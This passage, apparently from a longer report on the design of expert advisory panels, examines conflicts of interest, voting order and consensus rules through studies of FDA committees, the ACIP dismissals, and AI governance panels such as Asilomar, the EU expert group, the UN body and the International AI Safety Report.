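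Kennedy gave his reasons in *The Wall Street Journal*, writing that conflicts of interest had plagued the committee and that it had become a rubber stamp for vaccines. His best example was from the late 1990s, when the committee recommended a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in children. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in 1999 because it could cause a dangerous blockage of the bowel. A congressional inquiry later found that some of the members who voted had ties to companies developing rival versions. Kennedy also cited a 2009 report by the health department's inspector general, which found omissions in 97% of disclosure forms. That report covered the CDC's advisory committees in general, and the 97% was the share of forms that were incomplete, not the share of members with ties to industry.

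The department also gave a reason unrelated to conflicts of interest. It said the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, and that without removing members the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028.

In August 2025 Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA that the share of committee members declaring a conflict of interest at meetings fell from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. These data do not support the view that the committee was full of industry consultants, at least in recent years. The figures depend on what members declared, so they would miss undisclosed ties. But the CDC had put the declarations into a searchable online list in March 2025, three months before the dismissals, and anyone who suspected a particular member could have started by checking it.

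All 17 members replied in JAMA a week after their dismissal. They defended how the committee had vetted its members and managed their interests, and warned that replacing everyone at once had stripped it of experience and continuity. They had an obvious interest in defending their own record, but their objection to the method of removal is a good one. If a member has a serious conflict, an official can name it, let the member answer, and order a recusal or removal. Dismissing all 17 treated members with no declared conflict the same as those with one.

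### The replacements and the court

Kennedy named eight new members two days after the dismissals. The committee had previously recruited through public nominations and a long review, and SAGO's open call had taken months. The department reviewed the new members' finances only after announcing their names, and one of the eight withdrew during that review. The other seven met on 25 June.

Some of the replacements had interests of their own. The new chair, the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff, and another member, Robert Malone, had both been paid expert witnesses in lawsuits against the vaccine maker Merck. Such fees are a financial interest, just as fees from a manufacturer are. Several new members had also publicly criticised Covid-19 vaccines or the official response to the pandemic. These intellectual commitments would have been unremarkable on a panel that balanced them with opposing ones.

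Kennedy, the convener, also had an arrangement to receive fees for referring clients to a law firm that was suing Merck over its vaccine against human papillomavirus. During his confirmation he agreed to assign his interest in those cases to his adult son. This removed his direct claim to the money, but few people would think it enough for an adviser who owned shares in Merck to transfer them to an adult child.

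The new committee still voted in public, as the old one had. In December 2025 it voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending that every baby get a hepatitis B vaccine at birth, and viewers could hear the dissenters explain their reasons. In this respect the committee was more open than SAGO or the mission to Wuhan. A published vote shows how a panel divided, but not how a panel chosen differently would have voted.

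The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical organisations sued. In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy of the federal court in Boston suspended the appointments of 13 members and the new committee's votes. He found that the government had probably violated the Federal Advisory Committee Act, including its requirement of fair balance, which courts had seldom been willing to enforce. The ruling was preliminary and did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members, and the department said it expected a higher court to overturn it. As with the Climate Working Group, the court acted well after the advice had started to influence policy, when the new committee had been voting for almost nine months.

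## What studies of panel votes, industry ties and group judgement have measured

The panels in these case histories differed in subject, membership, sponsor and deadline, so nobody can tell from them what effect any single rule had. Measuring a rule's effect requires many similar panels answering similar questions. The best source is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which consults outside committees on its harder decisions about drugs and medical devices. A committee usually meets for a day, hears from the company and FDA staff, discusses the evidence in public and votes on questions the FDA has set. The agency publishes full transcripts, so researchers can see how members voted and which interests they declared.

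### Ties to one company and ties to several

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant had declared a financial conflict at 73% of the meetings, but members sat out a meeting because of a conflict only 22 times. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for disclosing too little.

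Lurie and colleagues could analyse votes from the 76 meetings that had a yes-or-no question about a particular product. They compared members with and without ties at the same meeting, because a good drug should attract votes from both groups. Members with a tie to any affected company were about 10% more likely to support the drug. Those with a tie to a competitor were about 20% more likely to support it, although a rival's consultant might be expected to oppose it. Ties to the drug's own maker had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings allowed that comparison. Lurie and colleagues offered two possible explanations, that the FDA screens direct ties more strictly or that a tie to any company reflects a generally favourable attitude to industry.

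Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, found a different pattern in a much larger data set of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the company that made the drug were more likely to vote in its favour, with an odds ratio of 1.49. Members with ties to both that company and its competitors voted much like members with no ties. The largest effect was among people who sat on advisory boards only for the drug's maker, with an odds ratio of 4.97. If 60% of members without ties supported a drug, these ratios would mean support from about 69% of members with ties only to its maker and about 88% of those who sat on advisory boards only for its maker.

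Pham-Kanter's distinction is plausible, since someone who consults for five companies has less to lose by displeasing one of them. But the votes can't show that the money changed anyone's mind. A company presumably fills its advisory board with people who already like its products, and they might have voted the same way unpaid.

Later research has not settled the matter. Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and the opposite link under a broader one. Expertise predicted votes better than either measure of conflict. After Congress made it harder for people with conflicts to serve, members' average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose. Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration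 Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed. A broader review in the BMJ, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, combined 21 studies and found favourable recommendations about 26% more likely where there were financial conflicts. That figure also covers opinion pieces and review articles, which one or two people can write without a vote.

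### When removing members changes the result

In February 2005 an FDA panel of 32 voted on whether three painkillers that posed a risk of heart trouble should be on sale. The Associated Press reported the totals. CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?*, relaying a New York Times investigation, reported that ten members had recently consulted for the drugs' makers or for a company with a similar drug, and gave the totals without their votes. Lurie and colleagues cite a figure that 93% of the ten members' votes favoured the drugs. How the ten voted can be worked out from that figure and the difference between the two sets of totals.

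| Drug | Whole panel, for and against | The ten with ties | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrex | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Bextra | 17–13 | 9–1 | 8–12 |
| Vioxx | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

Removing the ten members' votes reverses the results for Bextra and Vioxx but not for Celebrex. A favourable result reverses when the removed members favour the drug by more votes than the whole panel does. The ten favoured Bextra by eight votes, while the whole panel favoured it by four. The panel favoured Celebrex by 30 votes, so removing any ten members could not have reversed that result.

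An organiser would probably have replaced the ten members with ties instead of leaving their seats empty. If the replacements had split in the same proportions as the other members, the panel would have voted against Bextra by about 18 to 12 and against Vioxx by about 20 to 12. This assumes that the ten differed from their colleagues only in their ties. If they also treated the most patients in severe pain, replacing them would have changed the panel's knowledge too.

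Such flips seem to be uncommon. Lurie and colleagues found none when they removed everyone with a tie, although the vote became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, typically by three votes. Their test covered only the 43 meetings that had both a usable vote and a voter with a tie. It left out the painkiller panel, which met after the study period and which the FDA had classed as a general meeting rather than one about a product. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* nevertheless reported that none of the results at 221 meetings would have changed, and the FDA's supporters took this as proof that its policies worked. Ties rarely decide a result, but the exceptions will be close votes, which are often the controversial ones.

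### Ties the declarations miss

All these studies rely on what members declared. Krimsky and Schwab (2017), in *Conflicts of interest among committee members*, instead searched for undeclared ties among the 20 members of the committee that wrote a 2016 National Academies report on genetically engineered crops. They found that six had at least one financial conflict that was reportable under the Academies' rules, and that the report disclosed none of these conflicts. They didn't test whether the conflicts had affected the report's conclusions. Krimsky and Schwab also had commitments of their own, since Krimsky had served on the Cambridge citizens' board in the 1970s and Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, a campaign group.

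Panel members can also have ties to industry through an organisation they are involved in. FDA committees include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who seldom take money from drug companies personally. But in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) found that at 38% of 234 meetings from 2013 to 2022, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that received drug-company funding. At 11% of meetings, the group had received money from the maker of the drug under review. The representatives often did not mention these affiliations at the meeting. Kanter and Mankowitz did not measure the effect on votes.

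The evidence linking money to opinion is strongest for members of the public who speak at the meetings. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of praising the product. This matters for any panel that hears experts with a stake in the outcome as witnesses instead of seating them as members, as the American biosecurity board did with the flu researchers in 2012. The FDA screens the voters fairly thoroughly. No voting member needed a conflict waiver at its vaccine committee's October 2024 meeting, and a Pfizer executive took part without a vote, according to the FDA's *187th Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC) Meeting* (2024). The rules for other participants are less clear, and in 2026 the GAO asked the agency to publish how it decides whether guest speakers have conflicts.

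### Disclosure can make advice worse

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore questioned whether disclosing conflicts of interest helps. They had students estimate the value of coins in a jar seen only briefly and from a distance. Other students, the advisers, could inspect the jar closely and sent each estimator a suggestion. They paid some advisers for the estimator's accuracy and others more if the estimator guessed too high. Some estimators whose advisers gained from high guesses were told about this arrangement, and their advisers knew in advance that they would be.

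Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who were told of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than estimators who were not told. Cain and colleagues offered two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, and they may feel that a warning frees them from the duty to be fair.

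Later experiments suggest that the effect of disclosure depends on the setting. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. When advisers had to disclose any conflict, most avoided having one, and their advice improved. In *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019), Sah found that disclosure could reduce bias among advisers who had a strong norm of putting clients first. But Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013) that people can feel pressured to follow advice they distrust, because refusing it looks like an accusation. The pressure eased when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private.

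Expert panels differ from the pairs of students in the jar experiments because colleagues who know the subject can object if a member exaggerates, and the member has a reputation to lose. The experiments therefore don't justify keeping interests secret, but they give fairly good reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem. They also support having the convener publish the declarations before the first meeting, rather than having members disclose their interests to one another in person. It is less certain that public disclosure makes experts give up their ties, as it did in Sah and Loewenstein's laboratory. The FDA required more detailed disclosure from 2002, and Lurie and colleagues found little change in how often committee members had conflicts.

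### Voting one at a time or all at once

Until August 2007, FDA committee members voted aloud in turn, often explaining their votes as they went. At a 1999 meeting on Vioxx, the first member called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since August 2007, members have voted simultaneously, at first sometimes by a show of hands and later with electronic buttons, and have explained their votes afterwards. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA s’ Advisory Committees*, quote the FDA's explanation that early votes might influence later ones, "perhaps even subconsciously". The votes remained public, and Urfalino and Costa note that nobody seriously considered a secret ballot, although it would have removed the same influence.

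A simplified calculation shows why the voting order might matter. Suppose that each member privately judges a drug correctly 80% of the time, that their errors are independent and that the drug is beforehand as likely to be good as bad. The first two members vote yes. The third privately thinks the answer is no, but with two opinions against one, yes is more likely to be right, by odds of four to one. If the third member votes yes for that reason, the record won't show the doubt, and every later member faces the same choice. The first two will both be wrong 4% of the time, and the whole panel may then follow them. If 11 such members vote simultaneously, the majority will be wrong only about 1.2% of the time.

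Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated how often earlier votes swayed panel members, using 10,466 votes on 813 questions from before and after the change in voting procedure. Their model has two types of member, one who relies only on a private judgement and one who also takes account of earlier votes. About half of the members seemed to be of the second type, but earlier votes changed only about 9% of the votes cast in sequence, because they often agree with what a member already thinks or are too evenly split to change it. Temporary members were more easily swayed than regular ones (55% against 38%). An ad hoc panel consists entirely of newcomers, so its members may be more easily swayed than those of the average FDA committee.

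The 9% is an estimate from a model, since nobody can observe how a member would have voted alone. It may also count some sensible changes of mind as herding, because members explained their votes as they cast them and a good argument could have persuaded a later voter. Another study, *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, found that when a panel for heart devices split, members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, which looks like the reverse of herding. Perhaps the early speakers set the majority's view and the later ones objected to it.

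Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, thought that the new rule worked mainly by changing the discussion before the vote. A member who has to vote before hearing how the others voted has more reason to question them beforehand. Across 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016, unanimous results fell from about 45% of questions to 26% under the new rule, or to 32% after allowing for differences between the meetings. To measure how widely each discussion ranged, Chan and Markou used software that places words with similar meanings close together, and calculated how far the words in each transcript spread out. Discussions became broader after the change, which accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity. Members also shared the speaking time more equally, and the proportion of their questions that they put to one another rose slightly, from 8% to 10%.

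The FDA followed 97% of unanimous recommendations and 82% of majority ones. If the order of voting produced some of the unanimous votes, the agency gave those votes more weight than they deserved.

The evidence that simultaneous voting led to better decisions is promising but thinner. Companies or the FDA later withdrew, for safety or effectiveness reasons, 6 of the 70 drugs that committees had endorsed under the old rule (8.6%) and 5 of the 145 endorsed under the new one (3.4%). In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan called decisions by simultaneous vote "more than twice as effective". But if two of the withdrawn drugs endorsed under the old rule had instead been endorsed under the new one, the rates would have been 5.7% and 4.8%. The result for serious safety warnings is firmer. Among drugs approved without one, the share that later needed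 one fell from 33% under the old rule to 9% under the new one.

The FDA switched every committee to simultaneous voting at once, so Chan and Markou had no control group. The agency also tightened its limits on conflicts of interest at about the same time. Chan and Markou adjusted for members' conflicts and got similar results when they looked only at the three years on either side of the switch. These checks help, but a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the two reforms, and Cooper and Riskind attribute a change in voting over roughly the same period to the conflict rules. Still, simultaneous voting takes almost no extra money or effort, so the case for it doesn't need to be very strong.

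### Private estimates before and after discussion

A vote forces each member to choose a side. In structured elicitation, members instead give numerical estimates in private, see one another's figures and reasons, discuss them, and then estimate again in private. The organiser combines the second estimates, usually by taking the average or median. In the Delphi method, an early version, members exchange their views anonymously over several rounds.

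Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a certain type of laboratory will infect someone outside its walls within ten years. Their first answers are 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 60%. The median is 10%, but the average is 17.4% because one answer is far above the rest. In the discussion, the others learn that this expert counted infections among laboratory staff, which the question excluded, but also knew of two near misses they hadn't heard about. After the discussion, the five answers are 5%, 8%, 12%, 15% and 30%, with a median of 12% and an average of 14%. The panel can publish all five numbers with the reasons for the highest and lowest. If the most senior expert had opened an ordinary meeting by saying "about 5%", the near misses might never have come up.

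In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the evidence. Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two. Delphi did not consistently beat other structured methods. The laboratory versions often differed from the original, so these counts are only a rough guide.

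Victoria Hemming and colleagues ran a more realistic test in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018). They divided 76 people with varying expertise into eight groups, which estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. Measured against the outcomes, the groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals, and second-round estimates were more accurate than first-round ones. The participants worked remotely, so a panel with a few weeks could use the same method, although it would find it harder to write questions precise enough for numerical answers to be meaningful.

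### The argument over consensus

A panel that records its members' separate judgements still has to decide whether to issue a single conclusion. The philosophers John Beatty and Alfred Moore argued in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010) that a scientific panel's authority is better judged by the quality of its deliberation than by unanimity, and that a minority the others can't dismiss improves that deliberation. They proposed that members agree to let a position stand as the group's while saying openly that some of them still disagree. A dissenter who accepts this procedure gives outsiders reason to think the majority heard the objections.

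Beatty and Moore's proposal is attractive, but it depends on dissenters being willing to cooperate. The critics who stayed away from Asilomar were unwilling, as were the four members of the WHO's origins panel who withheld their names from its report. Under the proposal, outsiders could at least infer from such refusals that the procedure had failed to satisfy someone.

Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues raised a more practical objection in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). They feared that readers of the IPCC's new sea-level projection would remember the agreed range and forget the part left out, which could prove worst. The IPCC had projected a rise of 18–59 cm by the end of the century. That range excluded a possible speeding-up of the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists did not understand it well enough to agree on a number. After studying assessments of acid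 rain, the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet, Oppenheimer, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues concluded in *Discerning Experts* (2019) that the wish to speak with one voice can lead panels to understate a danger, and that panels should not treat consensus as a goal.

In *A Closer Look at the IPCC Report* (2008), Susan Solomon and other leading IPCC authors defended the report, pointing out that it had explained the omission. Its summary did include the statement that "larger values cannot be excluded". This defends the authors' honesty well, but a policymaker who needs a height for a sea wall can use 59 cm and can't do much with an unspecified larger value. A set of individual estimates, labelled as such, would have given that reader figures to use.

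Consensus also has a political defence. In a survey experiment reported in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy* (2014), Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for such policies. A panel that publishes every disagreement may therefore give opponents an excuse to do nothing, even when nearly all its members agree. This is a reason to publish the size of the minority along with its arguments, since readers who learn that two of twenty members disagreed are less likely to imagine an even split. The American biosecurity board's 12–6 vote on bird flu shows that a panel can report such a count quickly, and Britain's SAGE could have included one in its consensus minutes.

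### Questions with no track record

Drug approval is unusually easy to study because committees answer similar questions from clinical trial data, and some of their mistakes become known within years. But researchers mostly see mistaken approvals, because a good drug that a committee wrongly rejects rarely reaches the market. Similarly, when a panel stops a line of research, nobody learns whether the experiments would have been safe.

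The findings about discussion probably apply best to panels on emerging technology, because people defer to earlier speakers and keep quiet in front of senior colleagues whatever the subject. In Newham and Midjord's model, sequential voting does especially badly when members' information is poor, which would make simultaneous voting more useful to a panel on a new technology. But the gain from counting many opinions depends on their being independent, and experts on a new hazard have often read the same few papers. In the earlier calculation, 11 members who were each independently wrong 20% of the time produced a wrong majority about 1.2% of the time. If they all rely on one study that has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 20% of the time under any voting rule.

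The figures on industry ties apply less well to panels on emerging technology. Drug committees judge one company's product, so a researcher can tell whose side a tie favours. A moratorium affects a whole field, including scientists who receive no company money. Those scientists may resemble the committee members in Pham-Kanter's study who had ties to a single firm, because they too have only one source of income to protect, but nobody has measured whether they behave alike. The drug studies also counted only financial ties and left out intellectual commitments, which caused much of the trouble on the panels for nanotechnology and the origins of Covid-19.

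At least one large trial has tested structured elicitation on questions of this kind. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 169 people, about half of them specialists and the rest forecasters with good records on short-term questions, to estimate the risks of human extinction. Over several months the participants exchanged arguments, with rewards for persuasive ones, and revised their figures, but the two groups barely moved closer. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023) reports that the median AI specialist ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median forecaster with 0.38%. The tournament recorded the size of the disagreement and the reasons for it far better than a consensus statement could have, but its organisers could not score those answers for accuracy.

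## AI panels since 2017: the Asilomar principles, the EU expert group and the International AI Safety Report

Since 2017, researchers and governments have convened four prominent groups on artificial intelligence, and none of them published its members' private estimates of the risks. The organisers of a second Asilomar meeting kept only statements that almost everyone supported. The European and UN groups each negotiated a text that members could accept in outline. The British government gave one scientist the final decision on the International AI Safety Report.

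### The 90% rule at Asilomar

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers to the conference centre where biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975. It wanted to find out whether the researchers shared a vision for AI. Its *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) calls such conferences "invite-only", so the organisers again chose who took part.

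Participants came from companies as well as universities. They included Francesca Rossi and Guruduth Banavar of IBM, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Elon Musk, who had given the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants in 2015. The institute held a workshop for its grant recipients just before the main meeting, so it was funding some of the people whose agreement it sought. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains in some detail how the group arrived at its principles but mentions no declarations of interest.

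The organisers began with a long list of opinions from earlier reports, which they condensed into draft principles. They surveyed the participants before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the drafts, added new ones and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then asked all the participants which versions they supported, and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them.

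The procedure partly resembled the Delphi method, since people gave written opinions before and after a discussion. But a Delphi organiser reports how much the answers varied, while the institute's account omits the level of support for each principle and the versions that failed.

A 90% threshold gives small groups a veto. Among 100 participants, 11 can block a principle that the other 89 want. Suppose that 12 participants think talk of human extinction is a distraction, another 12 work for companies and oppose binding limits, and another 12 want to halt advanced AI altogether. The remaining 64 might accept a strong statement on any of these subjects, but none would reach 90%, so the final list would contain only principles that all three minorities could tolerate.

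The wording of the principles fits this pattern. One calls for planning for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their "expected impact", so someone who thinks that impact is close to zero can still sign it. Another, "Capability Caution", cites the lack of consensus as a reason to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.

Two signatories read that second principle very differently in their comments. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with it but was bothered that it seemed to imply superhuman AI was coming very soon. He worried much more about job losses and terrorists using AI. Roman Yampolskiy, of the University of Louisville, took it as a reason to assume that AI would become "maximally capable" and to prepare accordingly. Both men count towards the 90%, although they disagreed about how much to focus on superhuman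 AI, which is the most important question for anyone planning for catastrophic risk.

The rule did show that a large group of AI researchers and company staff would put their names to the words "existential risks", which was useful to know in 2017. The organisers could have learned more from the same survey if they had published the competing versions and the level of support for each. At the biologists' anniversary meeting in 2025, the organisers set the threshold at 10% and ended up with too many texts.

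### The European group and its red lines

The European Commission, the EU's executive, chose the members of its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence after an open call in 2018. Orgalim's *Europe's technology industries call for stronger sectoral approach in future EU guidelines* (2019) describes the group as 52 representatives of academia, civil society and industry. Orgalim, a federation of technology manufacturers, was a member.

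Nearly half of the EU expert group's 52 members came from companies or business associations, including Google, IBM, SAP, Airbus and Bayer. The chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, was a former president of Nokia. Consumer groups, trade unions and digital rights campaigners also had seats. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member, counted only four ethicists, although the panel appeared balanced.

Sorting members by employer may also have understated the companies' influence. The investigation *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* traced ties between large technology companies and the experts who did not represent business, and printed the experts' comments about those ties. Luke Stark, a Canadian academic who had turned down Google funding, told the investigators that it was almost impossible to work in AI research without industry money.

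The main dispute was about uses of AI that the group might declare unacceptable. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, the group first asked Metzinger, a philosopher, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define these "red lines". The two held several workshops.

Their proposals did not survive the negotiation. On 19 March 2019, three weeks before publication, Metzinger (2019) told an audience at the European Parliament that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more" and that the guidelines were "strongly industry-dominated". In a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he gave lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI systems that people can no longer understand and control as examples of red lines. He wrote that Ala-Pietilä gently asked him to take out the word "non-negotiable", and that industry representatives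 and other members who wanted a "positive vision" then insisted on removing "red lines" as well.

This account comes from one member, who had drafted the text that the others rejected. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared the member's disappointment, but he was not in the group and had helped with some of the unsuccessful drafting. The group's documents support at least part of the account. Its draft of December 2018 listed several "critical concerns" and said that members had not agreed on how serious they were. The final guidelines of 8 April 2019 kept a list of concerns, including citizen scoring and autonomous weapons, but ruled nothing out.

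The group dealt worst with loss of control. In the final text, it referred vaguely to long-term concerns and added in a footnote that some people counted superintelligence among them, while many others thought it unrealistic. Readers could at least see that there was a disagreement, but the group gave no names or reasons, and "some" and "many" are less informative than a count.

The guidelines also stated that the members supported the overall framework but did not necessarily agree with every statement in it. This disclaimer let 52 people put their names to one text, but readers could not tell which statements any of them rejected. Metzinger had to explain his objections in a newspaper, where few officials using the guidelines would see them. The group had worked on the text for nine months, which was enough time to include a page of minority statements.

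Other members were more positive. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who directed the trade association, called the result a "breakthrough" by a very diverse group. She helped lead work on the guidelines' assessment checklist. In *Laying down the law on AI*, the digital rights group Access Now, whose policy manager Fanny Hidvegi was a member, supported the values behind the guidelines but insisted that a voluntary framework could only be a first step. Neither statement addresses Metzinger's account of how the red lines disappeared. Access Now's view does suggest a respectable reason for leaving them out, that prohibitions belong in law and not in ethical advice that companies may ignore.

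Metzinger's judgement was more mixed than "ethics washing" implies. In extracts that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre published in *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was "not proud" of, but also the best text on the subject in the world.

Some of the red lines later returned. In its policy recommendations of June 2019, the same group advised banning the mass scoring of individuals. In 2020, two ethicists from the group complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits social scoring, but it doesn't cover military uses and so contains no ban on autonomous weapons.

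### The UN advisory body

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed 39 people to a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. James Manyika, a senior vice president of Google, co-chaired it with Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI. Members from other companies included Mira Murati of OpenAI, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Hiroaki Kitano of Sony. The American biosecurity board, by contrast, had heard the scientists with the most to lose as witnesses rather than appointing them as members.

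All of them served in a personal capacity, a common arrangement in which members do not speak for their employers. This makes clear who is responsible for what a member says, but it doesn't remove conflicts of interest. Manyika's salary and shares, for example, still depended on Google.

The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. It described the text as a "majority consensus" and added that members did not necessarily endorse every point. The report includes no count and no minority statement, so the majority could have been anywhere from 20 to 38 of the 39 members. The body also surveyed more than 300 outside experts on the risks and published a summary of their answers, so readers can learn more about the range of opinion outside the body than within it.

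The members did not recommend an international agency to monitor and enforce rules on AI, though they said governments might need one if the risks grew more serious. This conclusion directly affected the companies' interests, since Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would presumably be among the first companies such an agency inspected. But many governments were also unwilling to hand over such powers, and there is no evidence that the company members decided the matter.

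The body's main proposals, a scientific panel and a regular global dialogue on AI, were less contentious and moved fairly quickly. According to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), both went into the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024. The Assembly created the panel in August 2025, after what the article calls an "arduous" negotiation led by Costa Rica and Spain.

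### Thirty governments and one chair

The International AI Safety Report came out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and possible ways to reduce them. Britain supplied the secretariat and appointed as chair Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Bengio had already taken a well-known position on AI development, having signed a public letter in March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

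Each of the 30 nations invited to the summit could nominate one representative to the Expert Advisory Panel, as could the EU, the UN and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Many sent academics, but others sent officials. The interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), lists Canada's chief science adviser and a member of the European Commission's digital department. Japan's nominee was Kitano of Sony, who was then also on the UN body. Even officials who own no shares in AI companies often work for governments that want to attract those companies or intend to regulate them.

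Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety principles and procedures*, the nominees advise the chair, Bengio, who has "final decision-making authority". The rules also forbid policy recommendations. The UK government said the IPCC's practice had inspired its principles, but governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. Bengio needed no such approval, which probably explains how he could publish an interim report six months after the summit.

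By the second edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the contributors' page stated that the panel had provided "technical feedback only". In *International AI Safety Report*, a notice listing the panel, the UK government expects members to "share and promote the findings" in their own countries, even though somebody else had the last word on the text. The 2026 list names 29 countries and omits the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are based. The report is not a consensus statement by 30 governments.

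The report handles disagreement better than the three earlier groups did. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* sets a rule that the text should acknowledge where and why the wider expert community disagrees. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), applied this rule to loss of control. It reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group saw a modest probability that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

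Those three positions are more useful to a policymaker than one vague sentence that all three groups could sign. But unlike the 2022 forecasting tournament, the summary gives no figures, so a reader can't tell whether a tenth of the field or half of it thinks loss of control is likely.

The rule on disagreement covers experts in general, not the panel specifically, but the interim report did include one panel member's objection. Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, thought the report's language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, which might weaken its effect on policymakers. His short minority statement concerned tone more than evidence, but Bengio printed it under Seoighe's name. Neither the European group nor the UN body did the same for its dissenters.

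Company staff took part mainly as reviewers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies commented on drafts of the first full edition, while Bengio chose the writers. The contributors' page of an October 2025 update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2025*, shows where most of the update's writers worked. Some came from universities or the Alan Turing Institute, and others from AI governance organisations such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. This disclosure is limited, since it doesn't show who funds those organisations or whether a writer also advises a company.

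The chair's choice of writers is a larger risk here than company influence. A chair worried about catastrophe could unknowingly pick writers who share his worry. Government nominees and outside reviewers can object, but he decides what to do with their objections. The report's balance therefore depends heavily on one person's fairness and on whether he has other interests in the subject.

### Bengio's other roles

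Questions about those interests became public in 2026. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Peter Kahl (2026) pointed out that Bengio had chaired the report, advised a British research fund and led a project that the fund supported. Bengio also sat on the EU's scientific panel on AI and co-chaired the UN's new panel. Kahl, who writes a newsletter on governance, stressed that he was questioning the institutions and not accusing Bengio of anything.

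The first question is about the money for producing the report. In August 2024 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) awarded a £200,000 contract without competition to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) states that only Mila could supply the services, "owing to technical reasons". In April 2025 the department announced a second direct award of £720,000, due to run from June 2025 to March 2026, which brought the total to £920,000.

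DSIT explained the second award in a notice, *International Resource* (2025). The department needed an organisation to recruit, employ and pay the writers and production staff. As chair, Bengio determined the report's final scope and selected the writers and senior advisers. The department considered it essential that these people answer to him, and thought that hiring them through "Yoshua's organisation" would achieve this.

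This arrangement is a reasonable way to make a team accountable to its leader, and the notice doesn't describe the money as a payment to Bengio. But it also makes the team less independent of him. A writer who disagreed with Bengio about the evidence would be disagreeing with the person who selected them, while under contract with the institute he founded. A university with no connection to him could have employed the same people, though the department argued that no other organisation could provide the direct link it wanted.
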